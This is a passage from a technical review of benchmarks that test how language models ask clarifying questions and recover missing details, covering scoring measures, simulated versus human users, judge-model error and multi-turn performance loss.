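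They were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. GPT-5 gave the right number for 94% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 26% with three. Wrong answers were mostly too low. At *k* = 2, where the options include two lower and two higher numbers, models underestimated more than four times as often as they overestimated.

**Naming the set.** When the prompt did not reveal *k*, no model named exactly the right set for more than 40% of the logic problems with two missing facts, or for more than 20% of those with three. The instructions partly explain these scores, because they allowed up to four facts and told the model to choose the most informative combination, not the smallest one. A model that named both of the right facts and an unnecessary third therefore followed the prompt but was marked wrong. On problems with one missing fact, GPT-5 included that fact in 65%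 of its answers but named it alone in only 31%.

Revealing *k* removes this problem, but the scores were still low. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score with two missing facts, 35%. These results are also better evidence than QuestBench's that solving a problem and asking about it are different skills. Qwen3.5-27B solved every logic problem it received in full, but when one fact was missing and the prompt told it to choose exactly one, it chose the right fact 47% of the time.

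Most of the logic problems have several minimal sufficient sets, more than eight on average. Huang and colleagues designated one set for each problem and told the models which alternatives they could not ask about. Otherwise, a model could have named a different sufficient set and received no credit. A tester who scores questions against the fact that was removed faces the same problem.

### Enough facts and the right answer

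In the turn-by-turn protocol, the model asks for one fact at a time and can stop at any point, with a limit of ten turns. The prompt states that the initial facts are insufficient, so the protocol tests which facts the model asks for and when it stops, but not whether it would have asked without being told that facts were missing.

*Final sufficiency* is the share of conversations in which the facts the model has at the end are enough to determine the answer. *Final accuracy* is the share in which its answer is correct. Either can be higher, because a model can stop early and guess right, or gather every fact it needs and still make a mistake.

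The next table shows both for logic problems with three missing facts. The fifth column gives the expected accuracy of a model that always answers correctly when it has enough facts and otherwise guesses with a 50% chance of being right, which is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 for a final sufficiency of *s*. The last column gives the share of conversations in which the model kept asking after it had enough facts.

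| Model | Questions per conversation | Final sufficiency (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Accuracy expected with coin tosses (%) | Kept asking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.7 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5 | 85.8 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.7 | 75.8 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.8 | 40.5 | 67.5 | 70.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 | 38.0 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 29.0 |
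| Qwen3-30B | 3.7 | 27.5 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 23.3 |

The coin-toss figures are all within three points of the real ones. So for these models, accuracy on true-or-false problems is roughly final sufficiency plus half credit for every conversation that ended too early. As a result, the differences between models are about half as large in accuracy as in sufficiency. For example, GPT-5 leads Gemini 3 Flash by 30 points on accuracy but by 55 on sufficiency.

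In maths, where lucky guesses are rare, accuracy can fall well below sufficiency. On the easier maths problems with four missing facts, gpt-oss-120B gathered enough facts in 60% of conversations but answered correctly in only 32%, so at least 47% of the conversations in which it had enough facts ended in a wrong answer. Someone who saw only the accuracy score would have wrongly attributed all of these errors to the model's questions.

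A model can also choose good questions but ask too few of them. With one missing fact and *k* revealed, Gemini 3 Flash named the right fact for 78% of problems and GPT-5 for 59%. But with three facts missing, Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer than three questions on average and usually answered too soon, while GPT-5 kept asking. Neither model was best on every task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final sufficiency was only 38% in the logic table, but it reached about 91% on the gene problems with four missing facts, where GPT-5 reached 63% on one kind and 52% on the other.

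Final sufficiency has the same weakness as asking recall, because a model can raise it by asking about everything. In one of the two kinds of gene problem, about 85% of the tasks have no more than ten facts to ask for, and the model has ten turns. A program that asked for every fact on the list would have enough information in at least those 85%, far more than GPT-5 managed with four facts missing. Final sufficiency therefore has to be reported alongside the number of questions, as in the table above. GPT-5 led in logic, but in most conversations it asked at least one question it no longer needed.

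Huang and colleagues rejected any answer that came before the model had asked *k* questions, to see whether models stopped early because they couldn't think of anything better to ask. On logic problems with three missing facts, this raised Qwen3-30B's final sufficiency from 28% to 53% and that of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 56% to 66%. It made no clear difference to GPT-5-mini or gpt-oss-20B. The two Qwen models could evidently have found more of the facts by themselves. However, the model also learns from a rejection that it doesn't yet have enough information, which a real user often couldn't tell it.

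Models also often reached a higher final sufficiency in logic and biology when they spread the same number of questions over several turns, reading each reply before asking more, than when they asked them all at once. On the harder maths problems, some models did worse over several turns because they answered after one or two questions, before asking for everything they needed.

### Wrong questions and wrong order

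A wrong first question often does little harm if the model's second question is right. Huang and colleagues took logic problems with two or three missing facts and compared conversations in which the first question was right with those in which the first was wrong and the second was right. Final sufficiency differed by no more than five percentage points for 12 of the 14 models, and by no more than ten for the other two. The comparison leaves out conversations in which both questions were wrong, so it doesn't show how often models correct course immediately.

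This also qualifies an argument in QuestBench. Li and colleagues reasoned that *k* − 1 good questions reduce a problem with *k* missing facts to a problem with one, so accuracy on problems with one missing fact sets an upper limit for the harder ones. That holds if the model gets exactly *k* questions, but a model that gets more can do much better. With one attempt, GPT-5 named the single missing fact correctly for 59% of the logic problems. When it could ask turn by turn, it always obtained enough information, after about two questions on average.

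In medicine, the order of questions can matter as well. Huang and colleagues turned 59 diagnostic procedures from a textbook and clinical guidelines into decision trees, in which each finding determines what a doctor should check next. If a patient's pain is worst in the hand, the doctor next asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold. If they don't, the doctor asks whether a finger clicks or catches when it bends, which would suggest trigger finger. If the pain is worst in the forearm, the doctor asks a different question.

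The next table covers only conversations in which three findings were missing and the model obtained all three. It compares those that followed the order of the decision tree with those that did not, and gives the number of conversations in brackets. In the open-book condition, the model could read all 59 decision trees.

| Model | Right order (%) | Wrong order (%) | Right order, open book (%) | Wrong order, open book (%) |
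|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82 (61) | 62 (60) | 98 (243) | 93 (15) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 (22) | 40 (45) | 94 (195) | 89 (18) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 39 (23) | 26 (50) | 75 (155) | 63 (27) |

Huang and colleagues conclude that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy even when the model gets every fact it needs. But the findings are the same in any order, so question order and accuracy may have a common cause. A model that knows the guideline for hand pain is more likely both to ask in the right order and to draw the right conclusion. The open-book results fit this explanation for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B, because the gap shrinks from at least 20 points to about 5 when the models no longer need to know the guidelines. For gpt-oss-20B, the gap hardly shrinks. A tester could separate the two explanations by giving the same model the same findings in different orders and comparing its answers.

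The order of tests affects both the expense and the burden on the patient. A doctor who orders a laparoscopy, in which a surgeon inserts a camera into the abdomen, before a pregnancy test may end up with the same information as one who starts with the pregnancy test, but the patient has had an operation that might have been unnecessary.

### Questions in the model's own words

Most of MT-InfoSeek's questions come from a fixed list of facts, so a program can check them exactly. If a model writes its own question, the tester can instead measure how much the reply helps. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025) did this with HotpotQA-FLM in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*. They took trivia questions that require several facts from Wikipedia and deleted one of the facts. For example, the model might have to say when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes"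 was born, with a text that names the composer as Terry Riley but is missing the sentence with his date of birth.

Three models take part. The tested model writes a clarifying question. An answering model replies with one sentence from a list that includes the deleted fact and, on average, about 39 irrelevant ones. Another model then answers the trivia question with the help of that sentence. It is the same small model throughout, so differences in the final score come from the questions and not from the tested model's own knowledge. The score for a question is the share of the lost performance that the reply wins back:

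$$\rho = 100 \times \frac{\text{score with the reply} - \text{score without the fact}}{\text{score with all the facts} - \text{score without the fact}}$$

On 400 questions that one of the researchers also attempted, answers scored 53.0 for word overlap with the correct answer when a fact was missing and 71.7 when all the facts were given. The researcher's questions raised the score to 68.8, recovering 84% of the loss, and GPT-4o's raised it to 61.6, recovering 46%. Toles and colleagues state in their introduction that GPT-4o's questions recovered 48% as much missing information as human ones, but the figure from these results is 55%.

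Both figures overstate how well GPT-4o did. A dummy program that just repeated the trivia question recovered 30% of the loss, probably because the answering model tends to pick sentences that share words with the question. Measured from that baseline, the gain from GPT-4o's questions was only 30% of the gain from human questions. The comparison also effectively rests on about 114 of the 400 cases (28.5%), because in the rest neither the deleted fact nor any other sentence on the list could improve the final answer.

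GPT-4o sometimes asked for facts it already had. One trivia question was about the years in office of the president under whom Roger Egeberg served as an assistant secretary. The context showed that Egeberg served in the Nixon administration, but GPT-4o asked which president he had served under. The researcher asked when Nixon had been president.

Toles and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to ask better questions, using no human examples. For each training item, the model wrote up to 40 questions, with increasing randomness, until one led the answering model to return the deleted fact. The researchers fine-tuned the model on only these successful questions. The resulting model, Alexpaca, recovered 37% of the loss on the full set of 7,404 questions, up from 27% before training. GPT-4o recovered 42%.

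On the 400 shared questions, Alexpaca obtained the deleted fact more often than GPT-4o (189 times against 145) but improved fewer final answers (72 against 80). Its training rewarded it for obtaining one particular sentence, but a different sentence can sometimes be just as useful. This is the problem of several sufficient sets again, and a good reason to score how the reply affects the final answer instead of checking whether it contains the deleted fact.

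*MIRA-Math* (2026) lets the model word its own request but still has a checkable answer. Each maths problem is missing one value, which the model has to request. Another language model holds the value and provides it only if the request is precise enough. The tested model then has to solve the problem. Asking "Can you tell me more?" gets nothing, whereas in HotpotQA-FLM even a vague question gets a sentence in reply.

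### What formal problems leave out

People have to write the constraints, and they don't always agree on them. For QuestBench's maths tasks, three annotators translated each word problem into variables and equations, and they sometimes produced different versions. Li and colleagues kept every version that gave the correct answer. A request to "write the summary" has no equations, and two competent assistants could disagree about what they need to know. Real requests can also be missing a rule instead of a value, as when a user doesn't mention that the summary has to fit on one page.

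Formal problems also assume that the user can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies clarifying questions about software tasks, points out that a question can target the right information and still be useless. For example, a typical user can't describe the internal state of a cache manager. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives the user little idea of what information to provide. Toles and colleagues give the example of asking about someone's income. A question about whether it exceeds a threshold, such as $50,000, is easier to answer than one about the exact amount, and may be all that a tax question requires. In a formal problem, both would count as asking for the same variable.

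MT-InfoSeek counts all questions equally, and every problem in it can be solved from the available facts. In medicine, however, some facts can be learned by asking the patient while others require an operation, and some diagnoses remain uncertain after every reasonable test. A model that does well on MT-InfoSeek might therefore ask for a scan when a question about the patient's symptoms would have been enough.

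Some testers use a judge model to score these other qualities. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a system that asks doctors about gaps in their notes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each question from 0 to 5 on how much harm the gap could do, how much effort the question takes to answer, how specific it is, whether the source contains the answer, and whether the notes already cover it. A question about social history would score low for harm, while one about which side of the body a condition affects would score high because a mistake could injure the patient. These scores cover more of what makes a question good than final sufficiency does, but they are subjective and no program can check them.

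For realistic requests, the nearest equivalent to final sufficiency is a checklist of missing details. In their work on CLEAT, Huang and colleagues measured how many of these details their trained model obtained. On IN3, it asked about most of the vague instructions but obtained only 68% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On AskMind, it obtained every checklist item in 35% of conversations, a smaller share than it answered correctly. This gap resembles the one between sufficiency and accuracy in the logic problems, but it may arise partly because some AskMind checklist items don't affect the answer.

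Questions about tables are a good middle ground, because the tester often has the formula behind the answer and can compute the sufficient sets from it. Suppose a user asks for a company's profit in 2019, and the tester has deleted the cells for staff costs and all other costs. A checklist would contain both figures, but a model could instead ask for total costs, a single figure that the user is more likely to know.

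## Supplying the missing detail through scripts, simulated users and people

If a tester deletes two cost figures from a table and the model asks for total costs, the answer depends on who or what replies. A script that stores only the two figures can't answer. A language model playing the user might add them, and an accountant might already know the total. The rules for replying, or *reply policy*, are therefore part of the test, and testers who use the same tasks with different policies can get different scores for the same model.

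### One vague question under five reply policies

Suppose a user asks "What was the discount rate?" and the model replies, "Could you give me more context?" The table gives invented examples of typical replies.

| Who or what replies | Reply | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Script that returns the removed words | "for 2019" | The model answers 2.1% and passes |
| Program that looks up values | None, because the question names no variable | The model has to ask again or guess |
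| Lenient simulated user | "Sure! I need the rate for 2019." | The model answers 2.1% and passes |
| Strict simulated user | "Please ask about something specific." | The model has to ask again or guess |
| Person | "2019", "It's for the auditors" or "Like what?" | It depends on the person |

If the test allows only one question, the same message leads to a pass under two of these policies and a guess under two others.

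A fixed script gives every model the same words and avoids the mistakes that a second language model could make when simulating the user. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a model that uses the question tool gets back all the text that the testers removed, whatever it asks. The test therefore doesn't distinguish good questions from bad ones, since one vague question is enough to get all three details missing from a task.

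A program that looks up values, as in MT-InfoSeek, is equally consistent and returns only what the model asked for. But it needs questions in a fixed form, so it doesn't test whether a user would understand the model's wording. It also always has the answer, unlike many real users.

A language model playing the user can reply to questions in any wording, but it makes mistakes, and its instructions can be odd. The simulated user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has to answer "That is irrelevant" whenever its background text doesn't contain the answer. The model being tested could reasonably conclude that the detail doesn't matter, when the simulated user just doesn't have it. In *AskToAct* (2025), the simulated user refuses to answer if a message contains more than one question, so "Which year, and in which currency?" would get no answer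 even if one of those details was the missing one.

A person is the most realistic source of the missing detail, but also the slowest and least consistent. People in these studies usually play a role using facts from an instruction sheet, so they may care less about the result than a real user would.

### Strict and lenient replies

The reply policy affected the results in ClarQ-LLM when Gan and colleagues replaced people with a simulated user. GPT-4 collected all the details it needed in 37.7% of the English tasks when people answered its questions, but in only 29.6% when GPT-4o did. The researchers read the conversations and found that people usually answered "Is there anything else I need to know?" with something important. GPT-4o had instructions not to reveal details in response to that question, because a model could otherwise complete every task by repeating it.

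They also tried letting the simulated user combine several details in one reply. GPT-4o's success rate as the tested model rose from 48.5% to 54.2%, and it asked fewer questions.

There is a good argument for strictness when the replies are also used to train a model. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that if a simulated user reveals the goal even when asked generic questions, the model can earn its reward without learning to ask good ones. Their simulated user gives out facts only when a question is specific and relevant.

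Even then, the model learns to ask whatever questions the simulated user's policy allows it to answer. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, the simulated user had instructions to give one detail at a time and to deflect open-ended questions. An audit of 667 replies to one trained assistant found that 31% contained two or more hidden details. The assistant had asked specifically for only 18% of the revealed details, and had asked for 81% by topic. With real people, it also asked fewer yes-or-no questions than before training and more questions like "What should be included in the background?" That may well be a good question for describing an image. The audit shows that "open-ended" has no sharp boundary, and that a model can learn in training which questions a particular simulated user will answer instead of deflecting.

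### Planning with facts that only the operator knows

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, studied replies from people and from simulated users on the same tasks. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide (November 2026), has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. An agent gets a short request and incomplete records. An *operator*, either a person or a simulated user, has notes about what is different that day. The agent can ask questions, and the operator can send up to 15 messages. The agent then submits a plan, which it can revise up to twice if the operator rejects it.

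The operator may answer only questions about a specific object, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" A general question such as "Any other constraints?" gets no answer.

An optimization solver, a program that finds the best plan under given rules, scores each plan. The loss is 1 if the plan is infeasible, meaning that nobody could carry it out under today's true conditions. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The solver also calculates how much each hidden fact matters:

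$$\text{regret} = \min_{\text{plans}}\ \max\{\text{loss if the fact is false},\ \text{loss if the fact is true}\}$$

This regret is the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. It is zero if one plan is best either way. In a task about mixing sweets, for instance, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so asking about it would not help.

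A fact's regret depends on what else the agent knows. In a task with two vehicles, the first has to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40. This fact has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other notes. A 25-minute limit on rides has a regret of 0 for the first agent and 0.141 for the second.

Of the 235 hidden facts, 131 change the best plan once the agent knows all the others. Another 95 are *twins*, which take the same form as a fact that matters but leave the best plan unchanged. In the vehicle task, the twin is that the second vehicle must return by 10:40.

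### How people replied

Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, and wrote 321 replies. The agent was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The participants weren't experts, so they received the notes, an automatic check of each plan and an optional helper that pointed to the relevant note.

Tang and colleagues compared people with a simulated operator, a language model that had the same notes and rules but was not adjusted to match human behaviour. They differed most after a wrong plan. People rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without giving the correcting fact in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for the simulated operator. An agent told "Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00" can fix the plan without asking anything, but one told only "That won't work" still has to find out why.

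The agent initially did worse with the simulated operator than with people. Its first plan was infeasible in 48.5% of runs with the simulated operator and 32.9% of sessions with people. After revisions, the figures were 6.1% and 7.6%, so a test that scored only the last plan would have missed most of the difference.

The 43% figure comes from a small group of people with nothing at stake. A real dispatcher, who would have to deal with a late driver, might give the reason more often or might be too busy to explain.

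### Calibrating the simulated operator

Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a second simulated operator, CalOp, which produces each reply in three steps.

1. A program draws the type of reply at random, using the rates at which nine of the participants behaved in each way. It decides whether to accept a plan, reject it, hint or state the correction, and sets the length and the maximum number of facts.
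2. A language model selects the notes that the agent's message asks about. If the operator is rejecting a plan, the model picks a note that the plan violates.
3. A second call to the language model writes the reply, with real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

CalOp withheld the correcting fact after 48% of wrong plans, close to the 43% for people. On 11 measures of how operators reply, its average relative difference from people was 0.213, compared with 0.395 for the uncalibrated operator.

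Some of this agreement is built in, because the 321 replies in the comparison include those of the nine people whose rates CalOp copies. CalOp was also the best of several versions on this measure. A stricter check would use only the replies of the other ten participants.

The agent's final results are a more independent test, but they hardly distinguish the two operators. The average loss of the final plan was 0.117 with people, 0.100 with CalOp and 0.085 with the uncalibrated operator, so CalOp was closer to people. The final plan was optimal 81.5% of the time with people, 77.3% with CalOp and 83.3% with the uncalibrated operator, which was closer on this measure. With only 22 tasks, the uncertainty is larger than any of these differences.

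### Results for four models

Tang and colleagues then tested four models on all 43 tasks, with CalOp as the operator. Three are "Flash" models, which companies offer as faster, cheaper options, so the results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The last two columns give the shares of relevant facts and twins that the operator revealed before the first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible (%) | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts given | Relevant facts revealed (%) | Twins revealed (%) |
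|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43 | 38 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3 | 0 |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5–28% of their plans were infeasible, so missing information caused most of the failures. On the larger tasks, however, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash planned badly even with all the facts, with a loss of 0.59.

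The three models that regularly asked questions learned relevant facts only slightly more often than twins. On the 17 larger tasks in the main group, this difference disappeared. For those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the models barely prefer the facts that matter, but a sensible agent could show the same pattern, because it often can't recognise a twin until it has heard the answer. Before asking, it doesn't know whether the second vehicle has to return by 10:40, which is harmless, or by 9:30, which might ruin the plan. An agent that asked about both vehicles would learn the twin as often as the relevant fact. Even the best model learned only about half of the relevant facts, which is stronger evidence of a problem.

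The ban on general questions probably also makes the models look worse. A dispatcher who hears "Is anything different today?" would normally mention the driver who has to be back early. Ask2Decide can't show how often its models would succeed with a user who answers general questions, because its human participants also had to follow the rule.

The choice between the two simulated operators mattered less than whether the operator gave all the facts in the first message. On 24 of the tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was infeasible 16 times with CalOp and 14 times with the uncalibrated operator, but only once or twice when the first message included all the facts.

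### Whether results with simulated users carry over to people

Two other studies from 2026 compared people with simulated users on τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles customer-service requests such as returning an order. τ-bench doesn't measure clarifying questions directly, but the agent depends on details from the customer.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one. The simulated customers tended to provide names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, while people often gave just a first name and waited. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Asking for realism didn't help much either.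 When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect their findings, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate how often a model succeeds with people. The study used 18 tasks, chosen by how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. With people in the United States, GPT-4o succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had no simulated successes, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had three.

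The choice of tasks may explain part of this. The agent probably failed some tasks all five times through bad luck, so it would probably have done better on the hardest group in a second try, even with the same simulated customer. The study also shows that human users don't provide a single standard, since the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

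A simulated user can still be good enough to choose between two models. The image study *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* compared a model before and after training. With a simulated user who answered every question, the share of hidden details in the final description rose from 28% to 78%. The researchers then ran 456 sessions with 76 people, who matched their target images better with the trained model and answered fewer questions. The people and the simulated user thus ranked the two models the same way, but a 50-point gap is easy to reproduce. It is much less certain that a simulated user would correctly rank two models 3 points apart.

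### Checking a simulated user

The most basic check is whether the simulated user supplies the fact that the tester removed. Poelitz and McKenna measured this for facts removed from questions and from tables. Kuhn and colleagues labelled about 100 conversations by hand for each of their datasets. The simulated user gave the right clarification 98.8% of the time for trivia questions, but only 67.7% of the time for questions about two things with the same name. Some of its replies were true of both things, so they didn't show which one the user meant.

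A tester can automate this check with a program that asks about every hidden fact. If the program still can't solve the task, the problem is in the replies. Tang and colleagues' program found the best plan on 21 of 22 tasks with CalOp. On the other task, CalOp mentioned a football match but didn't say that it made someone unavailable.

Very small models may not simulate users reliably. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a simulated user with 7 billion parameters gave a reply consistent with what the user wanted in all eight cases inspected, while one with 3 billion did so in only one.

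The opposite error is *leakage*, when a simulated user reveals facts that the model didn't ask for. To measure it, a tester can send vague and irrelevant questions and count the facts that come back. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) makes this easier by requiring its simulated patient to list the ID number of every fact it uses. The same model writes both the list and the reply, though, so someone should check a sample for facts that the patient mentioned but didn't list. In the image study's audit, only 1–3% of the revealed details were unrequested.

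A simulated user may draw on facts it says it doesn't know. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) examines simulated people whose ratings of products and other items may reflect facts they aren't supposed to know. When told that they had never heard of an item, they denied knowing it every time. But the same model produces both the denial and the rating, so the denial doesn't prove that the rating is unaffected by those facts. It is safer to give the simulated user only the facts it needs. For the discount-rate question, it needs "2019" but not "2.1%". *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) goes further by hiding the user's preferences from the simulated user and having it give predefined replies when the agent asks for more.

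Human raters can also judge whether a simulated user's replies are realistic. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding agents, four annotators tried to pick the conversation with a real user from each pair. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, close to chance. This suggests the style was realistic, but a simulated user can write short, casual messages and still reveal too much. Raters should also judge whether a person with the same information would have disclosed the same facts.

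Finally, the tester can swap the model that plays the user to see whether scores change. Gan and colleagues measured success rates of 48.5% and 48.8% for GPT-4o with two simulated users. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where GPT-5.5 was the agent, scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points. But Seshadri and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score on τ-bench differed by 9 points depending on which of two Claude models played the customer. If scores change this much, a lead of a few points means little. Stable scores are only weak evidence that the simulated users are realistic, because different language models tend to be overcooperative in the same way.

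### Checking a judge model

A judge model needs its own check against human labels, with separate rates for its two kinds of error. Suppose it fails a share *a* of right answers and passes a share *b* of wrong ones. A model whose true accuracy is *s* then gets a measured accuracy of

$$s(1-a) + (1-s)\,b$$

If *a* is 5% and *b* is 20%, a model that is right 50% of the time scores 57.5%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 80%. The judge's errors reduce a 30-point lead to 22.5 points, even though it grades most answers from both models correctly.

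The labels have to cover the same kind of verdict the judge will give in the test. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated conversations as much more natural than people did, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Human labels can be wrong too. When Gan and colleagues compared their automatic marking with their own marking by hand, every disagreement was a human mistake. The automatic marking was unusually easy because the simulated user had to include the original wording of each fact, so a program could look for that wording in the conversation.

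If the judge and the simulated user pass these checks, a comparison with people can be fairly small. Zhou and colleagues recommend running all the tasks with simulated users and a smaller set with people, covering every subject area and both easy and hard tasks. The tester can then see whether the models rank in the same order with people as with simulated users.

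## Measuring recovery once the detail is supplied

The simplest measure of recovery looks only at the tasks that a model got wrong while the detail was missing. The *recovery rate* is the share of these that it gets right once it has the detail:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{tasks wrong while withheld and right after supply}}{\text{tasks wrong while withheld}}$$

This rate includes tasks that the model could not have solved even with every fact. The *recovered share of the loss*, the measure that Toles and colleagues used to score clarifying questions, allows for them:

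$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{accuracy after supply} - \text{accuracy while withheld}}{\text{accuracy with full information} - \text{accuracy while withheld}}$$

Suppose (with invented figures) that a model solves 90 of 100 complete versions, 30 of the withheld versions, and 75 once the user has supplied the missing detail. The number of correct answers fell by 60 when the detail was removed and rose by 45 when it was supplied, so the recovered share is 45/60, or 75%. These totals don't determine the recovery rate, which is the share of wrong answers that became right, because some right answers may have become wrong. If 48 of the 70 wrong answers became right and 3 of the right ones became wrong, the recovery rate is 48/70, or 69%. Perfect use of the detail would give a recovery rate of only 60/70, or 86%, because the model fails 10 of the tasks even in their complete versions.

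The recovered share is unstable when removing the detail barely lowers accuracy. If the model had solved 86 of the withheld versions and 88 after receiving the detail, the share would be 2/4, or 50%, and one more correct answer would raise it to 75%. Testers should therefore publish the three accuracies as well.

Some wrong answers become right when a model tries again without new information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large and a small model revised flawed responses with and without feedback. On the more natural of two datasets, the large model fixed 70% of the problems without feedback and 89% with it, while the small one fixed 26% and 53%. The 89% figure alone would overstate how much feedback helped the large model, which could make many of those repairs without it. A tester can measure the effect of retrying by having the model answer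 each withheld version again with no new information.

### Controls for how the facts arrive

A model that fails after a correction may be unable to use the detail, may have trouble with facts spread over several messages, or may be relying on its own earlier answer. A tester can separate these causes by giving the model the same facts in other ways. The table shows how this would work for the discount-rate question.

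| Version | What the model receives | Likely cause of the failures if this version scores higher than the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The vague question, its own answer of 2.9%, then a message that the user meant 2019 | |
| One message | The vague question and the year together | Something about the longer conversation |
| Clear version first | The year, then the vague question | The order of the facts |
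| Fresh conversation | Both user messages, without the answer of 2.9% | The model's own earlier answer |

The one-message control should keep the wording of the separate messages, because rewriting a request can change its difficulty. Everything else should stay the same too. *MAIGO* (2026), which trains models to handle such conversations, compares all its models using the same simulated user, task pieces, turn limit and scoring.

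A model that answers, receives a correction, and answers again has had two chances, so a test that counts the better answer gives it an advantage over a model that answers only once.

### Instructions split across several messages

In the best-known test of this kind, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into short pieces, which they call shards, and reveal them one by one. Their paper, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, and the code is public as Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

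In one of the original maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, the user first asks, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then, in separate messages, mentions his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. A model that answers just before the last message will probably say three hours, and then has to revise its answer to five.

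GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It revealed at most one piece of information per message and chose which piece to reveal next, so it could answer a clarifying question with the relevant fact. The prompt did not include a warning to the tested model that more facts would follow. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the user had no pieces left.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, with ten runs of each task in each form. The table gives GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

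| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces in separate messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Sending the pieces of a task in separate messages reduced scores by an average of 39% across all models and tasks. This is a relative loss, so GPT-4.1's fall from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries counts as 51%. When all the pieces came in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the new wording explains little of the loss.

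If anything, the scoring favoured the longer conversations. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version that they counted the model's best answer in each conversation, so a model could answer after every message, while the one-message forms gave it a single attempt.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when 31 of the instructions came in just two pieces, which is close to a test with one missing detail. But neither model lost much when translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. New sentences add to a translation without changing the part that is already there. A test of recovery needs tasks where the new detail changes the whole answer, as the melting snowballs do.

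### Lower ability and less consistency

Laban and colleagues divided the loss into two parts. *Aptitude* is a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs of a task, a measure of how well it does on a good run. *Unreliability* is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the details came in separate messages, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task.

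These measures are coarse for the four kinds of task that a model gets either right or wrong. When percentiles are calculated the usual way, a model that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and one that succeeds in only 2 both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A large fall in average success can therefore appear entirely as unreliability. The result does show that models could usually still solve a task in some runs after it was split up.

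Lowering the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it received the original instructions all at once. When the instructions were split across separate messages, unreliability stayed at about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. Small differences early in a conversation can lead to quite different answers later.

### Repeating the facts

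An obvious remedy is for the user to repeat what they have said. Laban and colleagues tried this on the four right-or-wrong tasks, with either one recap at the end or a recap of all earlier details in every message.

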